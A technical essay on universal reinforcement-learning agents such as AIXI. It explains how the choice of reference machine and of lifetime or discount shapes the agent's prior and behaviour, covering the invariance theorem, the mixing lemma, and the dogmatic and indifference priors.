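# How universal agents depend on their reference machine and on their lifetime

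## What a universal agent is, and the two choices it leaves open

A universal agent is an idealised decision-maker that begins with no particular knowledge of its surroundings and is defined for any surroundings that a computer program could simulate. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory defines the best action for an agent that knows how likely its surroundings are to respond in each possible way. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, applies when those probabilities are unknown. It includes every hypothesis that a program can express and gives more weight to the ones with shorter programs. AIXI follows the decision-theoretic rule but uses Solomonoff's weights in place of the known probabilities. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and researchers use it mainly as a theoretical account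 of what an agent with unlimited computing power would do.

The definition doesn't specify which computer to measure program length on or how far ahead the agent counts reward, so whoever uses it has to choose both.

### Actions, percepts and rewards

An agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment then returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t (such as a camera image) and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The history h_t is the sequence of actions and percepts before the agent's t-th action, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … a_{t−1} e_{t−1}.

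A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. An environment, ν, is a rule that gives the probability ν(e_t | h_t a_t) of each percept e_t after each history h_t and action a_t.

There are few other restrictions on the environment. It may react to something the agent did a thousand cycles ago, hide most of its workings, and contain traps, which are parts the agent cannot leave once it enters them. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, typically assume that the latest observation contains all the relevant information and that the agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI needs neither assumption, but it does need the true environment to be computable. The theory usually also assumes that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, so that a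 best action always exists.

The agent's goal is to maximise its total reward over some span of time, and the length of that span is part of what defines the agent. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, illustrates this with chess. Suppose each cycle is one move in an endless series of games, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it wins a game. An agent that maximises only the next reward will play terribly, because on almost every turn no available move earns a reward. An agent that maximises total reward over a span much longer than a typical game will try to win as many games as it can, as fast as it can.

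### Program length, the prior and the mixture

AIXI is not given the true environment, so it has to learn as well as plan. It starts with a weight for every candidate environment, based on the length of its program.

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer, given a suitable program. Fix one such machine, U, and call it the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is then

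K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while a random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. We extend K to environments by listing every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and defining K(ν) as the complexity of ν's position in the list. K depends on U, but the invariance theorem limits how much it can differ between two machines.

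The universal prior gives each environment the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

Each environment in the class gets a positive weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. The weights add up to at most one because, on a machine of this kind, no valid program is the beginning of another. In a looser sense, any prior that gives positive weight to every environment in the class is universal, and 2^(−K) is the standard choice.

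Averaging the environments under these weights produces the universal mixture, ξ:

ξ(e_1 … e_t | a_1 … a_t) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e_1 … e_t | a_1 … a_t).

The probability that ξ assigns to a run of percepts, given a run of actions, is the sum of the probabilities that each environment assigns to it, multiplied by that environment's weight. ξ is a semimeasure, which means its probabilities may sum to less than one. As Hutter (2000) explains in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, some programs stop or run forever without printing anything more. The shortfall is the weight on the percepts ending.

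AIXI has no separate learning procedure. After a history h_t, Bayes' rule replaces each prior weight by

w(ν | h_t) = w(ν) · ν(e_1 … e_{t−1} | a_1 … a_{t−1}) / ξ(e_1 … e_{t−1} | a_1 … a_{t−1}).

An environment gains weight if it gave the actual percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave them a lower one. If a deterministic environment gets a single percept wrong, its weight drops to zero permanently. Hutter's retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), describes learning this way, as the elimination of machines that no longer fit the history.

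### The decision rule, for a lifetime and for a discount

Take first an agent with a lifetime m, meaning that m is the last cycle whose reward it counts. After history h_t, AIXI's action is

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_t … e_m | h_t a_t … a_m).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The rightmost part adds up the rewards in one possible future that runs to cycle m and multiplies the total by the probability ξ gives that future. Each Σ adds up the results over the percepts that might arrive in one cycle, and each max picks the best action for one cycle, given everything the agent would have seen by then. The argmax at the front returns the first action of the best plan. The agent performs that action, receives a real percept, and repeats the calculation with a longer history and the same m. If two actions tie, the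 choice between them is arbitrary.

Because the sums and maxima alternate, a later action in the plan can depend on an earlier percept. An agent with enough cycles left can therefore give up some reward now for information that it expects will help it gain more reward later. This exploration follows from the formula, and its extent depends on the prior and the lifetime.

The alternative to a lifetime is a discount function, a list of non-negative weights γ_1, γ_2, γ_3 and so on, one for each cycle, with a finite sum. Write Γ_t for the sum of the weights from cycle t onwards. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after history h_t is

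V^π_ν(h_t) = (1/Γ_t) · E^π_ν [ γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} r_{t+2} + … | h_t ].

To calculate this value, we multiply each future reward by the weight of its cycle, take the expected total when π acts in ν, and divide by the total weight of all future cycles.

Dividing by Γ_t keeps values on one scale. Suppose γ_t = 0.9^t and a policy earns a reward of 1 in every cycle forever. Its weighted sum is 9 at cycle 1 and about 0.05 at cycle 50, although the future rewards are the same from both points. Dividing by Γ_t gives 1 in both cases. The normaliser never affects which action is best, because it is the same for all of them. It matters for any claim about the long run, because without it the values of all policies would shrink to zero, and a terrible policy would seem to converge to the optimal one.

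With a discount function, AIXI is the policy with the highest value under the mixture ξ after every history. Its action is

a_t = argmax_a (1/Γ_t) · Σ_e ξ(e | h_t a) · ( γ_t r + Γ_{t+1} · V_ξ(h_t a e) ),

where r is the reward contained in the percept e, and V_ξ is the value of the best policy from that point on. In words: for each action, go through the percepts that might follow, credit the immediate reward with the weight of the current cycle, credit everything afterwards with the remaining weight times the best value still available, average under ξ, and take the action with the highest result.

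Leike treats a fixed lifetime as a special case of this scheme, in which γ_t is 1 up to cycle m and 0 afterwards. Γ_t is then the number of cycles left, and value is the average reward per remaining cycle. With these settings, the discounted rule differs from Hutter's long formula only in how it treats the shortfall in ξ. Hutter's formula multiplies the whole reward sum by the probability that the percepts continue to cycle m, so a future that breaks off early adds nothing to the value, even if its rewards were high before the break. The discounted rule keeps those earlier rewards. Leike found that Hutter's formula does not correctly maximise expected reward, and regards the correction as a minor technical one.

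One identity from the same thesis makes the structure easier to see:

V^π_ξ(h_t) = Σ_ν w(ν | h_t) · V^π_ν(h_t).

The value of a policy under the mixture is its average value across the environments, using each environment's current weight. The reference machine affects this average only through the weights w, and the lifetime or discount affects it only through the values V^π_ν.

### Two machines, two first actions

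A toy example shows the effect of the reference machine. Suppose the class holds just two environments, L and R, and the agent has two actions, left and right. In L, left gives a reward of 1 in every cycle and right gives 0. In R, the rewards are reversed. On machine A, the shortest program for L has 10 bits and the shortest for R has 14, and on machine B these lengths are swapped.

Machine A therefore gives L a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1024, and R a weight of 2^(−14), or 1/16384. The ratio is 2^4, so the prior odds are 16 to 1 in favour of L. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 16/17 and 1/17.

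| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program for L | 10 bits | 14 bits |
| Shortest program for R | 14 bits | 10 bits |
| Prior odds, L to R | 16 to 1 | 1 to 16 |
| Expected first reward from left | 16/17 (about 0.94) | 1/17 (about 0.06) |
| Expected first reward from right | 1/17 (about 0.06) | 16/17 (about 0.94) |
| Best first action | left | right |

Changing the reference machine reverses the best first action. The agent has observed nothing yet, so no evidence favours either action, and both machines are universal. Each extra bit of program length halves a program's prior probability, so a difference of four bits changes it by a factor of 16.

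The amount of reward lost through the flip depends on the environment, and here it is very small. After the first reward, both agents know which environment is true and give the false one zero weight, so they act identically from cycle 2 onwards. If R is true and the lifetime is m, the agent on machine A collects m − 1 and the agent on machine B collects m. Under the discount 0.9^t, over infinitely many cycles, the values are 0.9 and 1 respectively.

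Now suppose the first action also fixes the reward for every later cycle, at 1 if the action was right for the environment and at 0 if it was wrong. This is Hutter's example of a choice between heaven and hell. The odds are still 16 to 1 and the agents take the same first actions as before, but if R is true, the agent on machine A now collects nothing and the agent on machine B collects m. The loss has grown from one reward to a lifetime of rewards. Hutter used the example to show that no single policy can do well in both environments. That is true whichever machine is used, but the machine determines which environment the agent does badly in.

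### What Hutter thought of the two choices

In his 2000 report, and again almost word for word in his 2003 exposition, Hutter wrote that AIXI "(slightly) depends on the choice of the universal Turing machine", and that the "only significant arbitrariness" lies in the choice of the horizon, the number of cycles the agent looks ahead. He gave as the reason for the first claim that program length is defined only up to an additive constant. He added that the model also depends on the sets of actions and percepts, but he expected no bias from them as long as they were simple enough (all strings of length 2^16, for instance). He considered the agent unique apart from the horizon and what he called unimportant details.

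He was openly undecided about how much the choice of horizon, m, matters. It might be of marginal importance, provided that m is very large and easy to describe, such as 2^(2^16), or it might turn out to be a central topic for AIXI or for planning in any AI system. He did not think that discounting settled the matter. A geometric discount, γ_t = γ^t with a fixed γ below 1, lets the lifetime go to infinity without trouble, but it introduces its own time scale, 1/(1 − γ), and somebody has to choose γ. The scale is 10 cycles at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, and the definition of AIXI gives no reason to prefer either.

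Hutter's 2012 retrospective still called AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined". He and Jan Leike helped to overturn that view in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which gives examples of universal priors under which AIXI misbehaves drastically. Researchers now treat it as settled that the choice of prior matters. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, mentions in passing that a bad choice of universal prior can stop AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

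That leaves two questions. How much does the reference machine matter once an agent has to act on its predictions? And does discounting remove the dependence on lifetime, or does it just replace an arbitrary lifetime with an arbitrary discount function?

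## How the reference machine sets the prior, and what the invariance theorem bounds

Each environment's program length differed by four bits between machines A and B. The invariance theorem limits how much program lengths can differ between any two universal machines, which is why Hutter expected AIXI to depend only slightly on the choice of machine.

### The theorem and its proof

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, give the definition of universality that the proof needs. List all machines of the relevant kind as T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on. A machine U is universal if it has a code word I(i) for each of them such that

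U(I(i) p) = T_i(p) for every program p.

The code word I(i) acts as a compiler. After reading it, U simulates T_i and runs the rest of its input as a program for T_i. No code word is the beginning of another, so U can detect where I(i) ends and the program starts.

Now take two universal machines, U and U′.

1. U′ is itself a machine, so it has a place in U's list. Call the length of its compiler c_1.
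2. Pick any object x, and let p be its shortest program on U′. The length of p is K_U′(x).
3. Put the compiler in front of p and run the result on U. U imitates U′ and prints x.
4. So U has a program for x of length K_U′(x) + c_1. The shortest one cannot be longer than that, which means K_U(x) ≤ K_U′(x) + c_1.
5. Exchange the machines and repeat the argument. This gives K_U′(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c_2, where c_2 is the length of the compiler that lets U′ imitate U.

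Let c be the larger of c_1 and c_2. Then

|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c for every object x.

This c is the compiler constant of the pair. Step 1 fixes the compiler before step 2 picks the object, so the same c works for a single digit and for an encyclopaedia. The compiler is like an interpreter for one programming language written in another. Once the interpreter exists, every program in the first language runs in the second with the same extra file.

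The complexity of an environment is the complexity of its position in a list, so the theorem applies to environments too. If the two machines have different lists, c also includes the length of a program that translates positions from one list to the other.

### What the constant does to the weights

The universal prior turns a sum of bits into a product of weights. If K(ν) can change by at most c, the weight 2^(−K(ν)) can change by at most a factor of 2^c:

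2^(−c) · w_U′(ν) ≤ w_U(ν) ≤ 2^c · w_U′(ν).

Changing the machine can raise one environment's weight by this factor and lower another's by the same factor, so the odds between the two can shift by up to 2^(2c). In the toy example, changing each program's length by four bits shifted the odds by a factor of 256.

| Compiler constant c | Largest change in one weight | Largest shift in the odds between two environments | Heads in a row that cancel the shift |
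|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 16 | 256 | 8 |
| 10 bits | about 1,000 | about a million | 20 |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 | about 10^60 | 200 |

The last column covers a simple case in which a coin is either fair or lands heads every time. Each head is twice as probable if the coin always lands heads, so Bayes' rule doubles the odds of that hypothesis with each head, whichever machine supplied the prior. A shift of 2^(2c) therefore disappears after 2c heads. If someone tosses the coin, 200 heads are enough to cancel even a bias of 10^60.

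In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) writes that c is of reasonable size for natural universal machines, but he does not define "natural". He counts 100 as reasonable, and perhaps even 2^30, but not 2^500. A compiler of 2^30 bits would take up about 134 megabytes, and the corresponding factor 2^c would have more than 300 million digits. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) writes that such constants "plague most results" in the field and lists identifying natural machines as an open problem.

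### A constant for each pair, but none for all pairs

By the invariance theorem, for every two machines there is a constant c such that, for every object, the complexities differ by at most c. No single c works for every pair of machines, though the theorem is easy to misread that way.

For any string x*, we can build a new machine V from U with two rules. If the first bit of the input is 0, V prints x* and stops. If the first bit is 1, V runs the rest of the input on U. V is universal, because a 1 followed by U's compiler for T_i is a compiler for T_i on V. The complexity of x* on V is one bit, and the complexity of every other string is exactly one bit more than it was on U.

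Now let x* be a random string of a million bits, whose shortest program on U is also about a million bits long. The complexities of x* on U and V differ by about a million bits, so the compiler constant of U and V is at least that large. Longer strings give larger constants, without limit. V's designer has moved the information in x* from the program into the machine, and K measures only the program's length.

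Leike and Hutter use another such machine in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and they can choose m as large as they like. They concede that this makes the machine unnatural, but neither the definition of universality nor the invariance theorem excludes it.

### The mixing lemma

V gives one string a one-bit program. The mixing lemma, from the same paper, does something similar for environments by working directly on the weights.

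Let ξ be a universal mixture with weights w(ν), and let ρ be any environment in the class. Choose rational numbers q and q′ with q > 0, q′ ≥ 0 and q + q′ ≤ 1. Then the blend

ξ′ = q · ξ + q′ · ρ

is also a universal mixture.

For the proof, write ξ out as a weighted sum:

ξ′ = Σ_ν q · w(ν) · ν + q′ · ρ.

This is again a weighted sum of environments in the class. Each environment ν other than ρ now has weight q · w(ν), and ρ has weight q · w(ρ) + q′. These weights are all positive because q is positive, and they add up to at most q + q′, which is at most one. Some program must also be able to approximate the weights from below. If a program can do this for the old weights, a slightly longer one can do it for the new weights, because q and q′ are rational.

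So any environment ρ in the class can have a prior weight arbitrarily close to one. If q′ = r and q = 1 − r for some rational number r below one, then ρ's weight in the blend is r plus (1 − r) times its old weight.

Suppose ρ has a complexity of 1,000 bits and r is 0.99. The weight of ρ rises from 2^(−1000) to just over 0.99, as if its program had shrunk by nearly 1,000 bits. Every other environment keeps a hundredth of its former weight, as if each of its programs had grown by less than seven bits, so someone who checked only those environments would hardly notice the change to the prior. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which can keep AIXI following any computable policy, is a blend of this kind.

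### Two ways to get a mixture from a machine

No machine appears in the lemma. Whether some universal machine yields the blended weights depends on how the mixture is derived from the machine, and there are two standard ways to do this.

One is to list the environments and weight each by 2^(−K(ν)), as in the definition of the universal prior. The other is Solomonoff's. Take a monotone machine, which reads its program and writes its output bit by bit and can never erase what it has written. Feed it coin flips instead of a program, and let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with x. A given program p comes up with probability 2^(−length(p)), so

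M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over every program that makes the output begin with x and has no shorter beginning that already does so. For an agent, the machine also receives the actions as a second input, and the output is the run of percepts.

Researchers had long known that the two constructions agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for sequences without actions, both give exactly the same set of priors, apart from a technicality about the empty string.

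The step from a machine to weights uses the definition of universality again. Every program that produces output on U consists of a compiler I(i) followed by a program p for T_i. Sort the programs in the sum by their compilers, and it becomes

M(x) = Σ_i 2^(−length(I(i))) · λ_i(x),

where λ_i(x) is the probability that T_i, fed with coin flips, prints something beginning with x. Since the λ_i cover every semimeasure in the class, M is a universal mixture. The weight of each component is one half to the power of the length of its compiler. With random program bits, then, the compilers don't just limit how far two priors can differ. Their lengths are the prior.

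Conversely, for any universal mixture there is a universal machine that reproduces it exactly when given coin flips as input. To construct the machine, we first split each weight into powers of one half. A weight of 3/8, for example, splits into 1/4 and 1/8. A standard theorem of coding then gives that environment one code word of 2 bits and one of 3 bits. It gives every other environment code words in the same way, and no code word is the beginning of another. The machine reads a code word and then imitates the corresponding T_i.

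For a single machine, the two constructions usually give different numbers. Weights of the form 2^(−K) depend on the shortest description of an environment's position in the list, while random program bits depend on whatever code word the machine has for it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* applies the result to environments with actions and calls the two definitions "equivalent, but not necessarily equal". The step from weights back to a machine matters more for the dependence on the machine because, combined with the mixing lemma, it implies that for every environment in the class and every rational r below one, some universal machine gives that environment a weight of at least r.

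Wood and colleagues also found that the equivalence does not cover every semimeasure that dominates the class. A semimeasure dominates the class if, for each member, its probabilities are at least some fixed fraction of that member's. All universal mixtures do this, but so do some other semimeasures. For every string x, some programs in a universal mixture print x and then nothing more, so the mixture loses a little probability at every length. Replacing the first bit of a dominant semimeasure with a fair coin flip gives a semimeasure that still dominates the class but loses no probability at the first bit. No universal machine can therefore produce it from coin flips, although some non-universal machine does. The difference matters little for prediction, because the convergence proofs need only dominance.

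### Why prediction survives a change of machine

Suppose some program generates the whole of a binary sequence α. Before each symbol, Solomonoff's predictor guesses the value that the mixture ξ makes more probable, and then it receives the true symbol. The number of wrong guesses, E, is at most K, where K is the complexity of the environment that produces α with certainty.

1. The environment that produces α has weight 2^(−K) and gives probability 1 to every beginning of α. So ξ(α_1 … α_n) ≥ 2^(−K), however large n is.
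2. If a guess is wrong, the mixture gave the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2. Each wrong guess therefore at least halves ξ(α_1 … α_n).
3. This quantity starts at no more than 1, so after E wrong guesses it is at most 2^(−E).
4. Hence 2^(−K) ≤ 2^(−E), and E ≤ K.

If an environment has a 1,000-bit program, the predictor makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses over the whole infinite sequence. Hutter's 2007 paper bounds a finer measure of error, which is one minus the probability that the mixture assigns to the correct symbol, summed over all time steps. This sum is at most K · ln 2, or about 0.69K, where K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest program.

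The invariance theorem implies that changing the reference machine raises the error bound by at most the compiler constant c. If c is 100 bits, a bound of 1,000 errors rises to at most 1,100. The same 100 bits can change the prior weight by a factor of about 10^30, but the bound depends on the weight only through its logarithm.

If the source is partly random, no predictor can avoid errors altogether, and the sensible comparison is with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, proves that for a computable source the universal predictor makes finitely many errors whenever the informed one does. The 2007 paper extends the comparison to decisions. Suppose each guess costs between 0 and 1, depending on the guess and the true symbol, and the informed predictor expects a total loss of L. The universal predictor then expects at most

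(√L + √(2K · ln 2))².

For L = 1,000,000 and K = 1,000, this comes to about 1,076,000. Raising K to 1,100 brings it to about 1,080,000.

A different prior would not do much better. Hutter shows that using any other prior that a short program can approximate from below lowers the bound by at most a constant. By a counting argument, a number of errors proportional to K is unavoidable in most environments. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise calls the bound for deterministic sequences tight, in a sense.

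All of this assumes that the predictor receives the same data whatever it guesses, just as a forecaster who predicts sunshine still sees the rain. Step 2 of the proof requires the true symbol after every guess, including the wrong ones, because that symbol reduces the weight of the environments that caused the mistake. Two predictors with different reference machines may disagree about every symbol, but both can correct their errors because they receive the same sequence.

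Hutter calls such settings passive. Taking an umbrella has consequences, but it does not affect the weather, so the loss bound covers it. By contrast, he calls a setting reactive when a patient may die from the wrong treatment, because the doctor's choice affects what happens next and therefore what the doctor observes.

### When the data are shorter than the program

A limit of K errors doesn't constrain a predictor on a sequence of fewer than K symbols, since even a predictor that is wrong every time stays within it. On Leike and Hutter's machine without programs of m bits or fewer, the limit doesn't constrain predictions of the first m symbols of any sequence.

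This failure can happen even in a mixture of two environments. Suppose the true environment always prints 0 and has weight 2^(−k), and the other is a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.6 and has the rest of the weight. Each zero multiplies the coin's weight relative to the true environment by 0.4, but the predictor keeps guessing 1 until the coin's weight falls below five times that of the true environment. This takes 6 wrong guesses for k = 10 and 74 for k = 100. If there are only 50 symbols to predict, the predictor with k = 100 gets them all wrong, even though an unbroken run of zeros is about as simple as a sequence can be. The mixing lemma extends the example to the full class. For any n, there is a universal mixture that gives the coin enough weight to make its first n guesses on this sequence all wrong.

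The bound also doesn't determine when the errors occur. After a sequence of n ones, such as a record of sunrises, the probability that M assigns to a zero is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n that is at most about 1/n, but it jumps when n has a short description. In Hutter's example, the predictor assigns a higher probability to doom on day 2^20 than on a comparable random day. Which numbers have short descriptions depends in part on the machine.

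Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical compiler can be arbitrary. In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2010), he writes that the choice of machine is irrelevant asymptotically but "seriously hinders applications to 'small' problems".

His remedy is to make the small problem large by putting everything science already knows, y, in front of the short sequence x and predicting the continuation of the long string yx. He supports this with a bound on future errors that uses the environment's complexity given the data so far instead of its full complexity. For example, if a picture that takes a million bits to describe keeps repeating, the original bound allows about a million errors, while the new bound allows only a small constant number after the first picture.

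Conditioning on prior knowledge y plausibly reduces the dependence on the reference machine for machines people would actually choose, but does not remove it. Complexity given y is still the length of a program on some machine, so it is also fixed only up to a compiler constant. Hutter claims only that predictions from yx are less sensitive to the choice among "reasonable" machines. However long y is, some universal machines have compiler constants that exceed its length.

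## Why the bound does not carry over from prediction to action

The proof that a universal predictor makes at most K errors works only if the true symbol arrives after every guess. An agent receives only the percept that follows the action it took, and doesn't learn what would have followed other actions. A change of reference machine that hardly affects a predictor can therefore change an agent's behaviour completely.

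### Seeing only the results of one's own actions

A predictor that guesses wrong loses one reward, and its guess does not affect the next symbol, so a limit on its errors also limits its loss. In Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, the first action fixes every later reward. An agent that chooses wrongly makes only one mistake and learns the truth from its first reward, but the small number of errors no longer limits its loss.

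In another of Hutter's examples, the number of errors grows exponentially with the complexity K. The agent has N possible actions, one of which always earns a reward of 1 while the others always earn 0. The agent can only find the right action by trying them one at a time, so for every policy there is an environment in which the agent makes at least N − 1 errors. Naming one action out of N takes about log₂ N bits, so K is about log₂ N and the number of errors is about 2^K. If N is a million, K is about 20. A predictor makes at most 20 errors on a sequence of that complexity, while the agent may make a million. If the environment announced the right action after each error, the agent would make at most one.

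The compiler constant c also affects the agent's bound more than the predictor's. Adding c bits to K adds c to the predictor's bound of K errors, but it multiplies the agent's bound of 2^K errors by 2^c. With c = 100, the predictor's bound rises by 100 and the agent's by a factor of about 10^30.

Hutter recognized in 2003 that the mixture ξ becomes accurate about the actions the agent takes, but that the agent's choices approach those of an agent that knows the environment only if ξ also becomes accurate about the actions it does not take. He acknowledged that this fails in some relevant environments. He proposed a more lenient standard, which follows the history that AIXI actually produces and counts the cycles in which an informed agent in the same position would have acted differently. By this count, the wrong turn into hell is a single error. He claimed that if AIXI's horizon grows without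 limit, the share of cycles with such errors tends to zero in every problem "of relevance". In the construction that follows, AIXI can make such an error in every cycle, in an environment with two levers.

### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* starts from any computable policy π, sensible or not, and any universal mixture ξ. From these, Leike and Hutter build an environment ρ with two rules:

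- As long as every action so far is the one π prescribes, ρ gives each percept the same probability as ξ does.
- From the first action that departs from π, ρ returns a fixed observation and a reward of 0 in every cycle, forever.

Since π is computable and a program can approximate ξ from below, a program can also approximate ρ from below, so ρ belongs to the class. By the mixing lemma, the blend

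ξ′ = ½ · ρ + (ε/2) · ξ

is then a universal mixture for any small positive rational number ε. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior. They prove that, after any history h in which the agent has followed π and for which V^π_ξ(h) > ε, the only optimal action under ξ′ is the one π prescribes. The proof has four steps.

1. While the agent follows π, ρ and ξ give every percept the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the ratio of their weights at its starting value, ½ to ε/2. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ρ and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ, however long the history is.
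2. If the agent follows π forever, it also expects the same future rewards from both. So V^π_ξ′(h) = V^π_ξ(h), which is greater than ε.
3. If the agent departs from π now, ρ pays nothing and ξ pays at most 1. The value of departing is at most 0 · 1/(1 + ε) + 1 · ε/(1 + ε) = ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
4. Obeying is therefore better. The agent takes the prescribed action, and its next history is again one in which it has followed π, so the argument applies again for as long as the value stays above ε.

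Take ε = 0.1, and suppose the true environment has two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.2 in every cycle, the right lever gives 1, and π always pulls the left one. Once the agent has learned the left lever's reward, it compares the following values.

| | Weight | Value of obeying | Value of departing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing environment ρ | 10/11 (0.909) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Original mixture ξ | 1/11 (0.091) | 0.2 | at most 1 |
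| Dogmatic mixture ξ′ | 1 | 0.2 | at most 0.091 |

The agent pulls left forever and gives up a reward of 0.8 in each cycle. Even if ξ assigned probability 1 to the right lever paying 1, switching to it would be worth only 0.091. If ξ's early estimate for the left lever falls below 0.1, a smaller ε has the same effect, because the estimate is always positive and settles at 0.2.

A single pull of the right lever would permanently reduce ρ's weight to zero, because the resulting reward of 1 is impossible in ρ after a departure. But the agent never pulls that lever, so it collects only data on which ρ and ξ agree. The prior odds therefore stay at 10 to 1 however much data it collects, whereas 200 heads were enough to cancel prior odds of 10^60 in the earlier coin example.

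The agent can leave π only if π's expected value falls to ε or below. Someone could free the agent by withholding reward, but they would have to withhold nearly all of it. If ε is a millionth, one reward in every 100,000 cycles is enough to keep a very patient agent following π.

This proof requires ξ to be one of the environments in the class. Leike removed this requirement in his thesis. For each environment ν, he adds a twin that behaves like ν while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. He then moves most of ν's prior weight to the twin. The agent cannot tell the two apart while following π, so it keeps following π as before. He concludes that Bayesian agents in general have this weakness if their environments can contain traps and the designer can reweight the prior freely.

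### A four-bit difference between machines

Every universal mixture comes from some universal machine, so there is a machine U′ that produces the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the lengths of the compilers between U′ and the original machine U. Running U's programs on U′ takes at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1 and 20 bits for ε = 0.000001.

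This is the only compiler that matters for the prediction bound. An object's complexity on U′ is at most its complexity on U plus 4, so a limit of 1,000 errors rises only to 1,004, but the agent built on U′ never touches the better lever.

In the other direction, U can run the programs of U′ with K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) extra bits, plus a constant. Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on itself, and K(π) accounts for the description of the policy. A policy like "always pull left" has a short description, so the compilers for a simple dogma can be short in both directions.

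For prediction, the compiler constant limits the total number of extra errors over an infinite sequence. In the lever example, the agent loses 0.8 reward in every cycle, so its total loss grows without bound. Leike concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

### Which policies AIXI can imitate

The condition V^π_ξ(h) > ε does little to protect the agent from policies that earn nothing. Leike and Hutter show in their first corollary that for every computable policy π and every δ > 0, there is a universal mixture for which AIXI's value at the start differs from π's by less than δ in every environment, including ones that no program can simulate.

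In the proof, k is a number of cycles large enough that the later cycles carry less than a fraction δ of the discount weight (Γ_{k+1}/Γ_1 < δ). With γ_t = 0.9^t and δ = 0.01, k = 44 is enough. There are finitely many histories up to that length, and V^π_ξ is positive after each of them, because ξ always gives some weight to environments that give reward from then on. Let ε be a positive number smaller than all of these values. The dogmatic prior for this ε makes AIXI follow π throughout the first k cycles, and its later actions change the value by less than δ.

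This guarantee needs a longer compiler than the lever example, because ε must now be small enough even for histories in which π has received no reward. For a rough estimate of the compiler's length, take any history and consider an environment that replays its percepts and then gives reward 1 forever. That environment's prior weight is a lower bound on V^π_ξ after the history. If there are two possible percepts, a program that replays 44 cycles needs about 44 bits plus some overhead, so ε has to be around 2^(−44) or somewhat smaller, and the compiler is a few dozen bits long. This is still well under the 100 bits that Hutter considers reasonable for natural machines.

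If the lifetime is finite, π need not be computable. Over m cycles with finitely many actions and percepts, any policy is a finite table, which a program can store. So for every policy there is a universal mixture under which its actions are the only optimal ones for the whole lifetime. This includes the policy of doing nothing and the policy that does worst in some particular environment.

### The indifference prior

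Leike and Hutter's other construction makes every action equally good. Suppose the actions are 0 and 1 and the agent has a lifetime of m cycles. The new machine U′ reads the first m bits of its program as a key, s, and passes the rest of the program, p, to U:

U′(s p, a_1 … a_t) = U(p, (a_1 … a_t) XOR s).

XOR flips only the actions whose key bit is 1. The key ends at cycle m, so U receives all later actions unchanged.

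Suppose m = 1 and, on U, the first reward is 1 with probability 0.9 after action 1 and with probability 0.1 after action 0. Program bits are coin flips, so the key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Whichever action the agent chooses, U receives each action half the time, and the expected reward is 0.5.

The general proof is the same calculation for m cycles. Every key has probability 2^(−m), so the new mixture is

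ξ′(e_1 … e_m | a_1 … a_m) = 2^(−m) · Σ_s ξ(e_1 … e_m | (a_1 … a_m) XOR s).

For any string of actions the agent takes, each of the 2^m keys s produces a different one of the 2^m possible scrambled strings, so the sum is the same for every action string. The one-time pad uses the same principle to hide a message by combining it with a random key of equal length. The agent may work out from a percept which key bit was just used, but this doesn't help because the next cycle uses a fresh bit. With n actions instead of two, the machine numbers them from 0 to n − 1 and adds a random key digit modulo n.

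With a lifetime of m, every policy then has the same value, so all are optimal. The agent's actions depend entirely on the rule for breaking ties. But the key must cover the whole lifetime. If the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the actions after cycle m count again and the theorem fails.

The machine described earlier, which has no programs of m bits or fewer, is much further from the original machine U than the dogmatic machine is. It needs m extra bits to run U's programs. U needs K(U) + K(m) bits plus a constant to run the other machine's programs.

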